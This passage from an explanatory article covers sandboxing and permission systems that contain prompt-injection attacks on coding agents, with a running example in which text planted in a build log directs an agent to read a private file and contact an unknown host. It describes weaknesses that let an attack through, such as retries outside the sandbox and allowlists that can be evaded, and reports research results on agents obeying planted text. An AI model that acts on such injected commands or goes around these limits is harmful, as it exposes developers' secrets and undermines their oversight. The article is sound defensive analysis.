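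A sandbox uses this power to restrict a command for as long as it runs. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS, where it is built in, and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, the limits also cover any scripts and programs that the command starts, so they would have applied to the command that 0DIN's setup script fetched from the internet. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each host name against a list.

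Suppose a developer asks an agent why last night's build failed, and a stranger has recommended a diagnostic in text that ended up in the build log. The agent issues a command that searches `~/notes.txt`, a file outside the project, for the word "hello" and then contacts `unknown.example`, an address unrelated to the build. Without a sandbox, both steps work because the developer's account has permission to do both.

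### What agents restrict by default

The makers' documentation gives different defaults for agents on a user's own computer.

| Setup | Reading `~/notes.txt` | Contacting `unknown.example` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code as installed, sandbox off | Works | Works |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Works | Blocked until the user or a reviewing model allows it |
| Codex as installed | Not among the actions that need approval | Blocked unless the user approves |
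| Cursor in its recommended mode | Works | Blocked, because the address is not on Cursor's list |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writing to the project and temporary folders. Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits on writing, but the user has to turn it on. If the user has also disabled permission prompts, Claude Code allows connections to addresses that aren't on the allowlist, even with the sandbox on, unless a strict allowlist is in force.

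The defaults restrict reading less, partly because ordinary programs need files from all over the disk, such as system libraries and certificates. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting that lets sandboxed commands read only the project, those system files and any folders the user lists. Claude Code has a similar setting. With either one on, the search of `~/notes.txt` fails too.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits a hijacked agent could send out private keys, and that without file limits it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

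### Programs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools, its web tools or local MCP servers. In the case of the Kubernetes scaling tool, the injected command ran inside the MCP server, so a sandbox around the agent's terminal would not have contained it. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar enclosure so that one boundary covers all of these.

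When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code can propose running it again outside. The user or a reviewing model normally decides, but a rule that permits the command also permits the retry. For example, a user who has allowed every command beginning with `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, has also allowed those commands to be retried outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off these retries. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs without one by default, but another setting makes it exit instead.

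### Builds that need the network

Cutting off the network is the simplest way to stop data from leaving, but software builds need it to download packages. Codex's cloud version therefore installs the project's dependencies in a setup phase with network access, then runs the agent offline unless the user enables the internet. This works well unless the agent needs another package partway through its work.

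Most other agents use a list of permitted addresses. By default, the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent allows connections to package registries and similar services. GitHub says the firewall does not cover MCP servers or setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may get around it. Cursor's default list also includes github.com and several file-storage services.

Such lists stop the connection to `unknown.example`, but they are weaker against an attacker who has an account on a permitted site. For example, a list of host names that permits GitHub does not restrict whose repository receives the data. Anthropic warns against allowing broad domains for this reason. It also says that its proxy, by default, relies on the host name a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach an unlisted host.

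In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) expect users to quickly disable a sandbox that has no network access, because it gets in the way of their work. They also describe harm that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project, then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, which the agent publishes with the project. They observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5.

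Both of those steps are reasonable alone, and a fixed policy that forbade either would be a nuisance. Adam and colleagues propose a small sandbox inside each tool, with limits that the user's program sets for every call. Automated analysis of the tool's code checks that its developers have used the sandbox wherever the tool accesses files or the network. The approach depends on those developers cooperating and on somebody supplying a good policy.

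### Keys that are worth less to a thief

Reading the file in the example would do much more harm if it held a password or an access key. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files, so commands can read them until the user names the ones to protect. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows that Codex users can make a project writable while denying access to its `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

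Claude Code can also mask a credential. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. An injected command that prints the credential therefore prints only the placeholder. It might still use the credential, because the proxy also inserts the real value into injected requests to those hosts. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts, which prevents theft and misuse but rules out tasks that need them.

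A stolen credential does less harm if it expires soon and permits little. After the theft of GitHub tokens through Codex's branch names, OpenAI reduced the tokens' scope and lifetime. When users attach cloud storage to one of Google's managed agents, the agent gets a token with reduced permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*.

Against an injected command, limiting a credential's permissions helps more than shortening its lifetime. A token that lasts ten minutes is still valid while the command runs. In Tenet's Cloudflare test, a credential that could only read the site's DNS settings would have stopped the agent from changing them, even though the agent had treated the planted text as genuine.

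### CapScope: separate powers for each agent

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to a whole session. CapScope (Bouras et al., September 2026) instead gives each agent in a team only the permissions it needs for its part of the work.

A power, or capability, has two parts. One is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing), and the other is a test of the arguments, such as whether a path lies inside `src/`. Let Σ be the set of capabilities that one agent holds. CapScope allows that agent to call tool *t* with arguments *a* only under this condition:

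```
some (e, φ) in Σ has  effect(t) = e  and  φ(a) = true
```

Here *e* is the type of effect and φ is the test. The session proceeds as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model reads the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the session.
3. The main agent divides the work among other agents and requests capabilities for each one. The harness drops any request that exceeds the limit.
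4. The harness checks every tool call against the capabilities of the agent that made it. It blocks a call that none of them covers and tells the model so.

Injected text can change the actions a model requests but not its list of capabilities, which is kept outside the model's input. In the researchers' example, a false notice about a signing key appears in the test output. The agent that runs the tests cannot edit source code, so it cannot install the attacker's key. Another agent can edit the code because it has to make the repair.

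Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs with one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. They planted the same text in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The text asked for a plausible but unnecessary action, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They ran each combination of repair and location three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 75 runs per set.

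| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action happened | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

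The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary and it did not forbid them. The shared policy had to permit everything that any agent needed, so the agent that read the injected text usually had permission to carry out the injected action. In the 75 runs with CapScope, the model attempted the injected action in 34, and the checks stopped it in nearly all of those 34. CapScope did not make the model less likely to attempt the action.

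All three successful attacks were among the 15 that came through AGENTS.md. The main agent reads that file before deciding which capabilities to hand out, so injected text can influence the request for capabilities as well as the action. CapScope cannot correct a request that stays within the session's limit.

Working with CapScope took about twice as long as working without restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions. A user who was present could have stopped these retries. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source. Such omissions would probably be more common in a large project than in these small repairs.

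In the build-log example, CapScope would check the two parts of the command separately. It permits common search programs even outside the project, but the program that contacts `unknown.example` would not be among the task's commands, so CapScope would block the whole line. CapScope would allow the search if the agent ran it as a separate command.

CapScope also checks only the command the agent issues. A test program it permits can run any code in the project, and CapScope does not monitor what that code does. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope still needs a sandbox underneath.

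### Argus: checks in the kernel

Argus, the system in Kashyap and colleagues' November 2026 paper, works at the kernel level, which CapScope cannot reach. It uses eBPF, a Linux technology for attaching small, checked programs to kernel events. An administrator can attach Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

Argus accepts text as the user's request only if it arrived through the keyboard, the command line or another channel set aside for the user. A model then lists the files and hosts named in the request and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards anything that does not appear word for word in the request. If the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, the agent may read that file but not delete it.

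Argus records harmless operations and lets them continue. It pauses a process that tries to contact a server, change files outside the project, delete files that existed before the session or stop an outside program. If neither the request nor the administrator's list permits the operation, a small language model judges whether the task needs it. Argus kills the process if the answer is no or comes too late. The agent keeps running, sees that its command failed and can try something else. By default, Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

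In the example, Argus would record the search of `~/notes.txt` but allow it, because reading an ordinary file sends no data out. It would then pause the process before the connection to `unknown.example` opened. The developer's request does not mention that address, so the process could continue only if the judging model approved.

Argus also keeps a list of sensitive files, such as those in the folders that usually hold SSH keys and cloud credentials. It identifies these files by location, not contents, so it would miss a key pasted into `~/notes.txt` unless the administrator had listed that file. If the command had read a listed file, Argus would have marked the process that read it and every process that received the data. A marked process needs the model's approval even to contact an address on the administrator's list, unless the user named that address. These marks resemble the source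 labels that FIDES attaches to data, but Argus tracks them through files and processes and needs no special agent.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with agents that ran real shell commands, and checked for each attack's effects independently of Argus. They ran every attack five times and counted it as successful if any run succeeded, which makes the rates higher than those for single attempts. These are the results for 111 attacks that did not try to disable Argus:

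| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper gives 38.9% for GPT-5.1 with Argus. Its breakdown shows that this figure also counts 15 attempts to disable Argus, which the figure without Argus leaves out.)

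Argus did best against attacks in build logs, the carrier in the example. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 15 to none for GPT-5.1, and from 15 to one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Argus did much worse when the injected text was in local files, search results or web pages, where 53% to 80% of attacks still succeeded against every model except Opus. Those attacks used file reads and web requests that look like the task's own, so Argus relied more on the judging model. That model can make mistakes, and the commands it reads may contain the attacker's words.

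Task completion fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points because the agent could usually recover from a killed command, even though GLM-5.2 had many false alarms. On GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of the full set of 126 attacks and Argus stopped 61.1%. The agents completed only 77% of their tasks with CaMeL but 98% with Argus.

All attempts to disable Argus failed because it runs under a separate account that the agent cannot access. The current version works only on Linux, and it cannot follow an attack that passes between agents running as separate programs.

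### Harm within the limits

No sandbox can block an action the task requires, so an agent allowed to edit a project can also damage it, and one allowed to publish a package can publish a bad one. Kashyap and colleagues exclude such attacks from Argus's guarantees, giving the example of wrong content in a file the user asked the agent to edit.

The harm also depends on whether the agent works on the user's real files or on a copy. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker's sandboxes block outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it, but by default the agent edits the user's real files, and its changes reach the user's computer immediately. If the agent worked on a separate copy of the project, the user could review the changes first. Programs outside the sandbox may later trust files that the agent wrote.

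### Audit records

When containment fails, someone investigating an injected command will find it listed in the operating system's ordinary logs under the account of the developer who was running the agent. A useful record also links the command to the user's request and to the text the model read just before issuing it.

Codex can export records of tool calls, including part of each result and whether the user or a setting approved the call, but this export is off by default. It also leaves out the user's prompts unless the administrator chooses to keep them, which protects private information but makes it harder for an investigator to tell whether the user asked for a command. Copilot's cloud agent reports blocked connections without any setup. If the firewall stops a request, GitHub adds the address and the command that tried to reach it to the pull request, where a reviewer is likely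 to see them.

In the build-log example, such a warning would tell the developer that a command tried to contact `unknown.example`, and the log would show where that command came from. Asking an agent to investigate would be risky, because the log still contains the stranger's text.
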